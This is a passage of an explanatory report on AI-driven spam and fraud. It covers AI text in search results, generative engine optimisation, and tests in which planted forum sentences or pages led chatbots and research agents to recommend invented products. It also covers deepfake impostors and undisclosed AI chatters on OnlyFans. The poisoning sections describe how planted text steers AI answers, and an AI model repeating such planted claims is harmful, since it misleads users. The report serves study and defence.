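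This conclusion fits the figures, but the test for a collapse is weak. Law plotted impressions by calendar month, not by the age of the page. If one page rises in June and falls in September while another rises in September and falls in December, their average can stay level even though both collapsed. The sample also misses pages that their owners had deleted after losing traffic. Search Console data is private to each site's owner, so the sample probably comes from people who had shared their data with Ahrefs, and that group is likely to include few owners of throwaway spam sites.

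The study measures AI text, and most of that text may not be spam. A software company's help page, drafted by AI and checked by an engineer, counts the same as an AutoBait slideshow. The 9% is therefore not an estimate of how much spam reaches the top of Google. Ahrefs also includes its detector in the tools it sells, and the message that marketers needn't fear AI suits the company because many of its customers are marketers.

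### Sites that rose and fell

In *It Works Until It Doesn't*, Ray followed more than 220 sites, or sections of sites, over time. They belonged to companies that more than a dozen sellers of AI writing tools had named as customers. Ray used no AI detector, since the companies or their suppliers had already announced that the companies used the tools. By May 2026, 54% of the sites had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, 39% at least half, and 22% at least three-quarters.

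The sites that declined tended to add pages rapidly for six to 12 months, reach peak traffic three to six months after their page counts peaked, and then lose most of the gain within a year. Many of the pages followed formulas such as "What is X?", "A versus B" or "Best X for Y", sometimes with the publisher's own product in first place. At least 40 sites began to decline around January 20, 2026, and Ray found losses of 40% to 95% by April among sites with self-promoting lists and similar pages. Google had not announced an update for that date.

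However, comparing a site with its own peak makes a decline almost inevitable. A garden centre whose website is busiest each spring would show a large loss every winter even if Google did nothing. Tool sellers also choose customers who are doing well for their success stories, so the next change is more likely to be downwards. Ray lists seasonality, competition and changes by the owners among the possible causes and doesn't claim that AI tools were responsible. A matched group of companies that hadn't bought the tools would show how much decline to expect anyway. Seasonal dips seem unlikely to explain why one site in five fell by three-quarters, but they could explain a good part of the 54%.

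The traffic figures are Ahrefs estimates, which Ray checked against a second company's data. During the November 2026 core update, Gabe found the results from such tools so erratic that only Search Console data seemed trustworthy. Ray also has a stake in the answer, having spent a decade helping companies recover from Google's updates. PPC Land's *The AI slop loop* (2026) describes Ray as a vice president at the marketing agency Amsive and founder of a separate consultancy.

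The consultant Glenn Gabe, who sells similar recovery services, looked at sites that fell at the time of a specific spam update. GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four of them without giving their names:

- A site on a subject where bad advice can do serious harm lost its rankings for more than 200,000 searches. It had filled templates with data for many countries and added text that a detector scored as entirely AI-made.
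- A shop-like site built automatically from Amazon's listings lost more than 14,000 searches. The text at the bottom of its pages typically scored 97% or higher for the probability of AI.
- A product-information site with more than 1.5 million indexed pages lost visibility throughout, including in sections where real users had posted. About 85% of its indexed pages came from templates.
- A site with more than 250,000 pages lost rankings or fell for nearly 25,000 searches. It sent visitors who clicked its main links to an even riskier site.

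Gabe doesn't name the detector. All four sites had already fallen, so we can't tell from them what share of spam sites the update caught. They show that AI text is often only part of a spam site's content, since templates and copied data made up much of theirs. Google had indexed 1.5 million pages of one site before the update hit it.

### Is a short life long enough?

This evidence could mean that Google removes most such pages in time, or that sites this cheap can make a profit first. Both readings depend on how much a site earns before Google removes its pages.

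If each of the imaginary houseplant site's 10,000 pages drew as many visitors as SE Ranking's did, the site would receive roughly 3,900 visits in its first two and a half months and 6,900 in 16 months. At $5 per thousand visits, it would earn about $20 before the collapse and $35 in all, against at least $220 in costs. The earlier example assumed nearly ten times as many visits per page.

For unedited articles on a new domain, the few good weeks probably aren't profitable. Google limits their earnings mainly by never showing the pages to many people, and less through the later collapse. The result also depends on the adverts. At $72 per thousand visits, the rate in Rijo's slideshow example, the same site would earn about $280 before the collapse and make a small profit. But visitors who want to know why a leaf is curling may not click through eight slides for the answer.

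The second reading is more convincing for sites that start with a reputation. Many of the companies in Ray's sample spent most of a year adding pages, and their traffic kept growing for some months afterwards. A spammer who could sustain the houseplant site's assumed traffic for a year would turn $200 into $900. This helps explain why some operators buy lapsed domains or struggling magazines even though text is almost free. Operators who target Google Discover have less need for a long-lived site.

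Google could shorten these profitable runs by acting sooner and on weaker evidence, but it would penalize more honest sites. Ray recalls that Google's 2023 and 2024 updates hit many small publishers, some of whom wrote original work by hand but had followed SEO formulas too closely. Many of the sites hit in 2023 still haven't recovered. A penalty does far less harm to a spammer with 100 disposable sites than to someone with only one site.

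## Can the answers of AI chatbots be spammed too?

AI chatbots that search the web can repeat claims that somebody planted there. In one test, this happened by the next day. But the chatbot has to find the planted text first, and whether it does depends heavily on the question.

### How a web page gets into an answer

A chatbot can answer from what its language model learned in training, or it can search the web first. If someone asks which fertiliser is best for a rare houseplant and the chatbot searches, it sends queries based on the question to a search engine, which returns links with short extracts. The chatbot's software may use only the extracts or open some of the pages. It can't pass unlimited text to the language model, so it cuts the text to a set length or keeps the passages that best match the question. The model then writes an answer from what is left and lists some of the pages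 as sources.

A false statement can pass through all these steps without anyone checking it. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites this case to show how much such systems rely on text that anyone can post. The joke wasn't written to influence an AI system, but an advertiser might post text for that purpose.

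Chatbot answers are especially vulnerable to spam when a question has few good sources. Dozens of gardening sites recommend fertilisers for roses, so one dishonest page is a small share of the model's sources. But if the only page about feeding a rare plant comes from a fertiliser company, no other source contradicts it. Researchers call such gaps "data voids". *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) uses the term for subjects on which chatbots may rely on poor material.

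### From clearer writing to fake experts

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI chatbots and AI search summaries mention or recommend something. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and tested how several kinds of changes to web pages affected their prominence in AI-written answers. The changes raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, though the effect varied by subject. Adding statistics, quotations and citations could help, as could a more authoritative tone. An honest publisher can do all of this. An answer has room for only a few sources, so if every competitor makes the same changes, much of the gain should cancel out.

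Optimizing content for chatbots becomes less honest when a company publishes a list of the "best" products in its field and puts its own first. People who read only a chatbot's summary may not learn who wrote the list, which they could see on the page itself. A marketer can also pose as a satisfied customer on a forum, or invent an expert or a news outlet to praise the product. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that rules for this kind of optimization should target disclosure, among other things. Disclosure seems a sensible target because all these methods work better when readers don't know who is behind the recommendation.

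### Tests with invented claims

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. It cited a supposed contest in South Dakota, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that AI tools including ChatGPT and Gemini had picked up the claim by the next day. The trick took about 20 minutes. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data show practically no searches for the topic. Germain's test shows that one page can be enough to influence AI answers, but it was close to the easiest possible case.

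In a later field test, researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week, according to *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026). Their posts on other topics mostly failed, which may be because an invented concept has no competing sources.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech ran a larger test without posting anything online. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open-source "research agents", programs that run many searches and write a report with sources. For each topic, the team picked the forum, video or other user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up, the team's software altered the search engine's extract by adding about 13 words that recommended something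 fictitious.

| Research agent | Runs in which it retrieved the altered page | Share of those runs whose report named the invented item | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

These rates are high for a single sentence, but a real spammer can't choose which words a search engine puts in its extract. The team therefore added a longer passage to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The passage made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but the invented item appeared in between 18% and 31% of all reports. Both tests assume that moderators leave the text in place. All three agents also wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may be less likely to repeat planted claims.

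Results varied widely by subject. When the agents retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. They never retrieved an altered page for weight-loss supplements, because few user-written pages came up repeatedly. So even a well-covered subject can be vulnerable if an agent keeps returning to the same few discussions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a set comparing products.

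After forum moderators reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation, the team tested 460 more questions about supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. Co-STORM recommended a non-existent compound in 46 reports, or 10%.

The team didn't try to manipulate commercial agents, since that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web, but it did count the sources those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 in OpenAI's equivalent, so a forum post might reach Google's product but rarely OpenAI's.

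### Can software filter out planted text?

Zhang and colleagues tried to detect the planted sentences using three measures of how predictable a text is to a language model, since earlier attacks on AI systems had often used garbled text. The planted sentences were slightly more fluent than genuine forum posts. Shown one of each, a detector using the best measure would pick out the planted one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only if it flagged the more fluent text.

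Blocking eight forum and social media sites stopped the attack. In a test on Co-STORM, blocking them lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still think blocking these sites makes answers worse, because the score doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience. They may be right about restaurants, but for medical questions the protection seems worth the loss.

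Cruder manipulation may be easier to discourage. *E-GEO* (2025), a study of online shopping, found that a simple instruction to flag questionable content penalized overt manipulation. Such an instruction might not catch a plausible recommendation from a supposed customer.

### A network that sells recommendations

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a commercial GEO operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three content platforms for other brands that these accounts promoted, and found 3,755 accounts that appeared to work together. They analysed 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 articles as paid promotion. They inferred this from the articles and the accounts' behaviour, except for the two articles they had bought. They didn't select for AI-written articles,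 so humans may have written some of them.

Many of the accounts pose as news outlets or experts. The median account on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, has nine followers, but a small following matters little if AI assistants find the articles. The network mostly promotes ordinary goods and services, such as skincare and exam preparation. On its main Bilibili accounts, articles that rank or recommend products grew from 16% of promotions in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

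To promote one client, a bicycle maker, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles, many of which ranked it as "king" above four "queens". Baidu's assistant Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers about road bikes. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

The team asked nine AI assistants nine questions that the articles targeted. The assistants cited 1,580 pages that the team could retrieve, and the network's accounts had written 4.5% of them. The share rises to 7.2% with apparent copies on other sites, and to 20% with every page that mentions the client, though that includes genuine coverage. On the strictest count, Wenxin had the highest share, 18%, largely through Baidu's own publishing platform. ChatGPT, which the team tested using an older model, cited no pages traceable to the network's accounts or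 their copies. These shares would probably be much lower for questions that the network hadn't targeted.

In a second set of 14 questions, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named a leading brand. The clients were lesser-known companies, but the study had no comparison group of similar brands that hadn't bought articles, so it can't show whether the articles got them named. Some clients appeared in nearly every answer and others in almost none, and those with more articles weren't named more often.

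Good public information seems to limit the articles' influence. When the team asked whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, a fifth of the answers cited the network's articles defending it. Even so, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the firm's regulatory penalty.

### How often chatbots cite AI-made pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 pages the chatbots cited through Pangram, an AI detector, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8% of its sources, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

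The true shares may be higher, because Pangram did not flag 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-made. People may have written some of those articles, though. The 16% covers all AI text, not just spam, as do Ahrefs' figures for search results.

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, looked for signs of GEO instead. Their detector flagged 8.9% of 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries. The share rose from 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. Part of this rise may be an error, because newer pages are more likely to contain AI text and the detector presumably flags some ordinary AI text as GEO. In tests, its false-alarm rates for AI-written and human-written pages differed by about 11 percentage points.

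### Google's rule of May 2026

On May 15, 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. The old definition, as quoted by Search Engine Land, mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating search systems into ranking content highly. The new wording covers AI Overviews and Google's conversational search, AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

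Little is known about how Google enforces the rule. Google has run three spam updates since then, but outsiders can't tell how many sites lost visibility for manipulating AI answers. The sites with self-promoting lists that Ray tracked began to decline in January 2026, before the change. This fits Google's statement that the rule wasn't new, though Google never confirmed why those sites declined.

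Google can demote a website built to mislead its AI summaries, but it can't demote Reddit over one planted comment without losing millions of genuine ones. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the Cornell Tech research as evidence of this difficulty. Much of the work of filtering out spam therefore falls to volunteers. Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, says in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that research agents increasingly rely on the judgement of Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors. Google's policy also doesn't apply to ChatGPT or other companies' chatbots.

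In China, publicity changed the articles more than it changed the amount of activity. In March 2026 a national television programme showed a GEO service getting AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days, and regulators then began a campaign that covered malicious GEO. Tang and colleagues found that the share of the network's main Bilibili promotions with titles promising a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common, and the number of accounts posting each month didn't fall.

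### From a mention to a sale

None of these studies measured sales. Adverts on a planted page may earn little, because someone who reads the chatbot's answer may never open the page. The spammer needs the chatbot's mention to lead to sales, or a client who will pay for the attempt.

Suppose 10,000 people a month ask for a product recommendation, 30% of the answers name a planted brand, and 1% of the people who see it buy, at a profit of $10 each. The monthly profit would be $300. Germain's hot-dog article would have earned nothing, because hardly anyone asks the question it answers. The answers that are easiest to manipulate often have the smallest audiences. Private clinics and financial advisers may still profit from a small audience, since one customer can be worth thousands of dollars.

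PPC Land's *How brands manipulate ChatGPT to dominate AI search results* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that a growing number of businesses spend substantial sums on GEO. This shows demand, but the buyers may not know whether they get their money's worth. Their purchases can also lose value quickly. Reddit supplied a steady 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations until August 7, 2026, then largely vanished from them within six days, according to figures from the analytics company Promptwatch reported by Lawfare. A company that had paid for Reddit comments to influence ChatGPT would have lost most of that exposure in a week.

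GEO vendors get paid whether or not their clients sell more, and they also use the method to promote themselves. Tang and colleagues found 2,628 articles advertising GEO services on the network's accounts since 2025. When the team asked AI assistants which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promoted.

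## How does fake creator fraud work, and what stops it?

Fake creator fraud means taking money from fans by posing as a real creator or by presenting an invented person as real. Each fan has to believe in the creator long enough to pay. Someone posing as the adult performer Jessieanna Campbell apparently took $150 from one fan. A website would need 30,000 visits to earn that much at $5 per thousand visits, the rate assumed for the houseplant site.

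Many documented cases involve OnlyFans, a website where fans pay creators for pictures, videos and private messages. Many of its creators sell pornography. OnlyFans keeps 20% of each payment, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

### eWhoring before AI

In *Understanding eWhoring*, Hutchings and Pastrana (2019) analysed 6,519 posts from tutorial threads on Hackforums, a large underground forum, to reconstruct how the business worked. Their method, crime script analysis, breaks a crime into steps to show where someone might interrupt it.

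The seller first buys a pack of pictures for about $20, preferably showing the same person both clothed and naked. Most of the pictures were copied without permission from places like pornography sites, social media and "revenge porn" sites, which publish private sexual images of former partners. The seller then gives the person a name, an age and a reason for needing money. Some tutorials included ready-made backstories. Customers come from dating sites, chatrooms and social networks, and pay for pictures, a sexual conversation or a video call. For the calls, some sellers used software that joined recorded clips so that the woman seemed to respond.

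Suspicious customers asked for proof, such as a photograph in a particular pose. They could also run a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online. Once too many sellers had used a pack, customers could trace its pictures, and websites blocked them. Forum members called such a pack "saturated". Sellers therefore kept needing new packs, and supplying them became a business of its own.

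Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring eWhoring*, suspect that forum members wrote tutorials partly to create demand for packs. They counted almost 73,000 people who had discussed eWhoring on ten forums between 2008 and 2019, though about four-fifths had written fewer than ten posts on the subject. Only 661 people posted evidence of their earnings, usually screenshots of payments. These earnings totaled about $511,000, an average of $774 each, or about 18 sales at the average payment of $41.90. One seller documented $18,097 between March 2017 and December 2018, roughly $820 a month.

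These earnings claims are boasts, and people can fake screenshots. People who earned nothing had no income to post, which raises the average, but others may have shown only part of their income, which would lower it.

The team also ran reverse image searches on a sample of pictures from 1,255 packs and found 74% of those pictures elsewhere online. An AI-made picture of an invented woman has no original to find, and a seller can make as many as the customer will buy, so image generators weaken the main limit on the old trade. Language models can also hold the conversation with the customer.

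### Posing as a real creator

In August 2026 USA Today reported that fraudsters were using AI to impersonate OnlyFans creators. Malwarebytes' *Scammers target OnlyFans users with deepfakes* (2026) summarises their method. The fraudsters made videos from a creator's photographs with a synthetic voice and posted them from fake TikTok accounts. They moved interested fans to private Snapchat messages, then offered exclusive content for money sent through Cash App, an app for payments between friends. As soon as a fan paid, the fraudsters blocked them.

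One fake video of the creator Elaina St. James had distorted teeth and frozen eyebrows. In *Deepfake OnlyFans accounts are scamming fans and putting creators at risk*, Truță (2026) argues that such flaws matter little because people watch short clips quickly on small screens, and most of the persuasion happens in private messages. Truță's employer, Bitdefender, and Malwarebytes both sell security software, and both companies' accounts depend on USA Today's reporting.

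The impostor keeps the whole payment, since no subscription platform takes a share. The real creator loses possible income and often gets the blame. Campbell told USA Today that fans often wrote to ask why she had taken their money and blocked them. Another creator said that angry fans had come to her home and that she was sometimes scared to leave it.

Impostors can also work without AI. NBC San Diego describes fraudsters who copied young women's Instagram profiles and linked the copies to a site resembling OnlyFans. The site asked for credit card details in exchange for sexual content that didn't exist.

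AI widens the range of possible victims because an image generator can make nude pictures from ordinary photographs, so a fraudster doesn't need to find stolen nudes. In the first week of January 2026, strangers began telling the influencer Kylie Brewer about an OnlyFans page in her name. Somebody had made nude pictures of her with Grok, xAI's chatbot and image generator, according to 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I’ve Ever Felt*. When Brewer opened one of the links to the account, it was already gone, Complex's *Influencer Says AI Deepfakes Were Used to Make Fake OnlyFans Account* reports. 404 Media calls the culprits harassers, so humiliating Brewer may have mattered more to them than the subscription money.

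### A new face on somebody else's video

In 2024, 404 Media found Instagram accounts that took popular videos of real models and sex workers, replaced the women's faces with AI-generated ones and used the results to sell subscriptions. An account for "Adrianna Avellino" had 94,000 followers and linked to a $5-a-month page on Fanvue, a competitor of OnlyFans. One of its videos had appeared two days earlier on the account of the Australian model Ella Cervetto. "Sophie Skye" had 258,000 followers and charged $20 a month on Patreon. Each account put the same invented face on the bodies of several different women.

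Subscribers pay for a woman who doesn't exist. 404 Media couldn't tell from the comments whether viewers had been fooled or didn't care. The account's operator gets the money, less the platform's fee, and the woman who made the original video gets nothing. She may never find out. The footage is real apart from the face, so the change is hard to spot without the original. Fortune (2024) reports that a model named Suarez learned of an impostor called "Elizabeth Reid" because viewers recognised Suarez's parents' home in the background.

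The victims need not be famous. One YouTube tutorial with 340,000 views demonstrated the method on a stranger with just over 2,000 followers.

Meta, which owns Instagram, deleted the accounts that 404 Media sent it, and Fanvue suspended one while it investigated, but the practice continued. 404 Media later reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts. Elaina St. James told its journalists that she and other adult creators were now competing directly with such accounts, many of which used stolen material.

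### Invented people presented as real

"Jessica Foster", supposedly a soldier in the US Army, began posting on Instagram in November 2025. All her pictures were AI-made, including those that showed her with President Trump, and with Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky. The account gained a million followers and sent them to an OnlyFans page that sold pictures of feet. The page was free to join, and tips added up to hundreds of dollars per post, according to Raw Story's *MAGA fans duped into signing up for OnlyFans by AI model*, which took the figure from a Daily Beast summary of a Fast Company article.

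The fake soldier probably duped far fewer people than the "million patriots" claimed in that article's subheading (Diaz, 2026, reposted as *Post-truth and beyond*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some commenters said Foster was AI, while many others just praised her looks. Followers may also include bots and people who enjoy the joke. If each post earned $300, that would be 0.03 cents per follower, and a few dozen enthusiasts could have paid all of it.

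Foster's creator used politicians to attract an audience, and others use film stars and athletes the same way. Indicator, a publication about online deception, investigated AI influencers who appeared in faked pictures with celebrities and then sold synthetic nudes. All but one had a page on Fanvue. Most didn't disclose on Instagram that they were synthetic.

Sellers can offer pictures of an invented woman without deceiving buyers if they clearly label her as AI. They deceive buyers when they claim she is a real soldier, or let a lonely fan believe she reads his messages.

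### When somebody else writes the messages

Even on a real woman's account, a fan may be paying to talk to a stranger. Some creators sign up with management agencies, which hire "chatters" to answer messages in the creator's name and sell pictures and videos. The fan thinks the creator is writing, and the creator, the agency and OnlyFans all earn from the conversation. Fans may also share secrets and photographs of themselves that they meant only for the creator.

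Several agencies told Reuters in July 2024 that they used AI to exchange sexual messages with subscribers without the subscribers' knowledge, according to The Star's *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2024). Digital Watch's *AI chatbots impersonate OnlyFans creators* adds that one of these agencies, NEO Agency, managed about 70 creators and used its chatbot for half of them. The chatbot made small talk and gathered personal information that could help sell more. Botly, an Australian company, instead offered software that drafts replies for a human to send. It claimed to serve more than 100,000 chats a month.

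Fans may encounter AI before they subscribe. In *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, Arntz (2026) warns that personalised replies and voice notes make it harder to tell a person from a chatbot.

Some creators sell AI conversation openly. In October 2026 the OnlyFans star Lily Phillips launched a $9.99 "AI twin" that offers sexual chats, photographs and videos, according to IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026). An earlier chatbot of the performer Amouranth reportedly made $34,000 on its first day. So some fans will knowingly pay to chat with an AI, and perhaps some of the agencies' customers would have too. The agencies that didn't disclose their software presumably expected that doing so would reduce sales.

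### What happened when fans sued

The use of chatters has led to several lawsuits in the United States. In *N.Z. v. Fenix*, which has produced the most rulings, subscribers sued OnlyFans' operator, Fenix International, and a group of agencies in California. They alleged that the agencies gave chatters telemarketer-style scripts and used special software that let a team share one account. They also said that OnlyFans should have noticed, because people in distant places were logging in to the same accounts.

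The first dispute was about where fans could sue, because OnlyFans' terms require disputes to be heard in the courts of England and Wales. In April 2025 the judge let the Californian plaintiffs keep their case in California, because moving it would have substantially reduced their right to bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Three plaintiffs from other states lost the same argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025). A federal judge in Illinois told two subscribers there to take a similar case to England, according to The Village Voice's *OnlyFans, Chatter Scams, and the Long Road to England*.

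In December 2025 the California court dismissed the complaint but let the plaintiffs revise it. The court fined the plaintiffs' lawyers a total of $13,000 for filing briefs that contained errors made by ChatGPT, according to *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog.

The revised complaint did only slightly better. On May 19, 2026, the court permanently dismissed the racketeering and fraud claims and most of the contract claims, according to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026). The plaintiffs hadn't specified which false statements each of them had seen and relied on, or shown that OnlyFans and the agencies worked together as a criminal enterprise. The court let them try again with an unfair competition claim against the agencies and two contract theories against OnlyFans.

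One claim went forward, under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which forbids businesses that supply videos from knowingly disclosing what an identifiable customer watched. Fans had given "creators" their full names and photographs of their faces, and chatters could see these alongside the videos the fans had requested. The court found this enough for the claim to proceed against the agencies but not against OnlyFans, according to Tushnet's *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026).

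OnlyFans also relied on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The court accepted this defense where the fans blamed OnlyFans for failing to police messages, but rejected it where they relied on the company's own promises of "genuine" and "authentic" connections. OnlyFans still defeated the fraud claim, partly because its terms disclosed that third parties might be involved.

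These rulings decide which claims the plaintiffs could bring and where, but not whether undisclosed chatting is fraud. A future plaintiff who kept the advert, the messages and the receipts might do better, especially against an agency.

### What the platforms allow

The main subscription platforms have different rules about AI.

| Platform | AI pictures and videos | AI in conversations |
|---|---|---|
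| OnlyFans | Must clearly feature the account's verified creator and carry a label such as #ai | Terms in July 2024 banned chatbots from writing messages |
| Fansly | No photorealistic AI content since June 2025 | No AI dealing with users without human oversight |
| Fanvue | Invented people allowed with a label; copies of real people only with consent | Creators can automate messages and voice notes |

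OnlyFans requires creators to label AI-generated content, according to terms dated May 2026 and quoted word for word in ConductAtlas' *AI Generated Content Must Be Labeled* (2026). Its help pages also require the content to feature the verified creator, according to Passionfruit's summary in *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned* and an anonymous guide, AI Creator Ops' *OnlyFans for AI creators* (2026), which reports the rule as of May 2026. A creator may therefore use AI to give herself a new background or outfit, but may not sell pictures of an invented woman. The smaller adult platform iWantEmpire has a similar rule and also requires the performer's stage name to begin with "AI" or "Animated", according to its guide to *AI-Generated and Animated Content* (2025).

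The analyst firm Sacra's *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (2026) states that Fansly's ban left Fanvue as the only major adult subscription platform to fully embrace invented creators. Sacra estimates that Fanvue's annualized revenue rose from $40 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2025, and its *AI Commoditizes OnlyFans Creator Attention* attributes some of this growth to AI personas and automated messaging. Fanvue therefore has a commercial reason to welcome invented creators, while OnlyFans has a commercial reason to protect the idea that fans are paying for a real person's attention.

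Platform rules don't always prevent deception. OnlyFans' terms already banned chatbots when NEO Agency was using one for about 35 creators. On Fanvue, the AI label sits at the bottom of the creator's written profile, and Fanvue tells fans in *How do I know if a creator is AI?* to scroll down and check before they subscribe. Fans who miss the label can't get a refund on the grounds that the creator is AI. Indicator found that sellers seemed to manipulate their Fanvue profiles to partly hide the label. A fan who arrives from an unlabelled Instagram account believing the woman is real has little reason to look for it. A label on every picture and at the top of every chat would be much harder to miss.

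### What an identity check can catch

OnlyFans has told Ofcom, the British media regulator, that an outside company verifies its creators. Fanvue puts the people behind AI personas through the same verification as human creators. These checks can stop children from opening accounts and should stop most people who try to register as someone else. They also give investigators a name if an account turns out to be fraudulent.

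Verifying an account holder's identity doesn't by itself establish who appears in the pictures. When Indicator asked about the Jessica Foster page, OnlyFans replied that it belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified. OnlyFans later told reporters that it had removed the page because creators must be verified human adults. NDTV, citing the Washington Post, reports that the page was removed because the creator had not been verified. OnlyFans's two statements could both be true if a real adult passed the check and then posted pictures of somebody who doesn't exist. OnlyFans may also have made a mistake. Either way, Indicator was able to subscribe to the page before it was removed.

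The same gap lets someone pass an identity check honestly and then sell a video of a real person who never agreed to it. Reuters found 128 complaints to American police about sexual images that appeared on OnlyFans without consent, most of them from women who accused former sexual partners. To catch this, a platform has to compare the faces in videos with its records and ask for each person's consent. Face-swapped videos could still be a problem, because they put one person's face on another person's body.

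Chatters are even harder to detect, because the creator's identity and pictures are genuine. A platform would have to look at how the account is used after it opens. Logins from several countries at once are a clue, as the Californian plaintiffs argued, but a creator may legitimately employ an assistant. OnlyFans' terms allow for this by making creators responsible for their content even when someone else helps run the account.

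None of these checks affects a fraudster who never uses the platform. In the case USA Today reported, the fan saw a video on TikTok, chatted on Snapchat and paid through Cash App. The name "OnlyFans" made the offer believable, but OnlyFans had no account to verify or payment to stop. Cash App transfers arrive within seconds and are very difficult to recover. A fan's best protection is to ignore the link in the message and find the creator's verified account independently. A request to pay outside the platform is a better warning sign than visual flaws such as odd-looking teeth, which will probably disappear as the software improves.

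Social networks can remove the fake accounts that first attract fans, but these are easy to replace. NDTV reports that after the original Foster account disappeared, copies appeared with the same AI-made pictures.

### What the law can do

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. It also requires platforms to remove such images quickly when a victim asks. The law fits Kylie Brewer's case well because the pictures were sexual and showed a recognisable woman.

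It fits the rest of fake creator fraud less well. A TikTok clip of a clothed creator inviting fans to chat isn't a sexual image, even if it leads to a theft. An invented woman such as Jessica Foster has no privacy to protect. A woman whose body appears under an AI-generated face may struggle to show that she is identifiable, and removing the image wouldn't return a fan's $150.

Creators who sell sexual pictures can have less protection than people who keep them private. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed an OnlyFans creator's proposed class action against X, where somebody had shared his photographs. He had sued under a federal law on non-consensual images. According to Varona (2026), in *X Corp. Beats OnlyFans Creator's Revenge Porn Suit*, the judge reasoned that the law allowed damages only if someone had used fraud or misrepresentation to produce the images, and nobody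 had. The judge also relied on Section 230 to shield X, according to Complex's *OnlyFans Model’s ‘Revenge Porn’ Lawsuit Against Elon Musk and X*.

A creator who owns a video can also use copyright to demand the removal of copies, but must find them first. The OnlyFans creator CeCe Rose says her team found 371 fake accounts in one day, according to IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Claims She's the 'Most Catfished Woman on the Internet'* (2026). Some creators pay private companies to find and report such accounts. Malwarebytes notes that much of the stolen material is on servers abroad, where domestic law has little force.

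Taking money by pretending to be someone else is already fraud, with or without AI, but it is difficult to get anyone to pursue it. In 2019, Hutchings and Pastrana could find no prosecutions for eWhoring. They suggested that many customers never realise what has happened or are too embarrassed to report it, and that police rarely prioritise small losses. They also doubted that Britain's "revenge porn" law at the time would apply, because it required intent to cause distress and these sellers wanted money.

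### How common is it?

There is no good estimate of how many people run these schemes, how many fans pay or how much they lose.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the nearest academic measurement, examined AI imagery on TikTok and Instagram, most of which may have nothing to do with fraud. Only 6.42% of the TikTok accounts that posted AI imagery also had a history of posting ordinary content, which suggests that AI imagery there comes mainly from accounts devoted to it. The study also mentions a growing number of accounts that specialise in sexual AI content. It doesn't establish how many viewers paid for anything or thought the people in the pictures were real, and its Instagram figures come from only 13 accounts.

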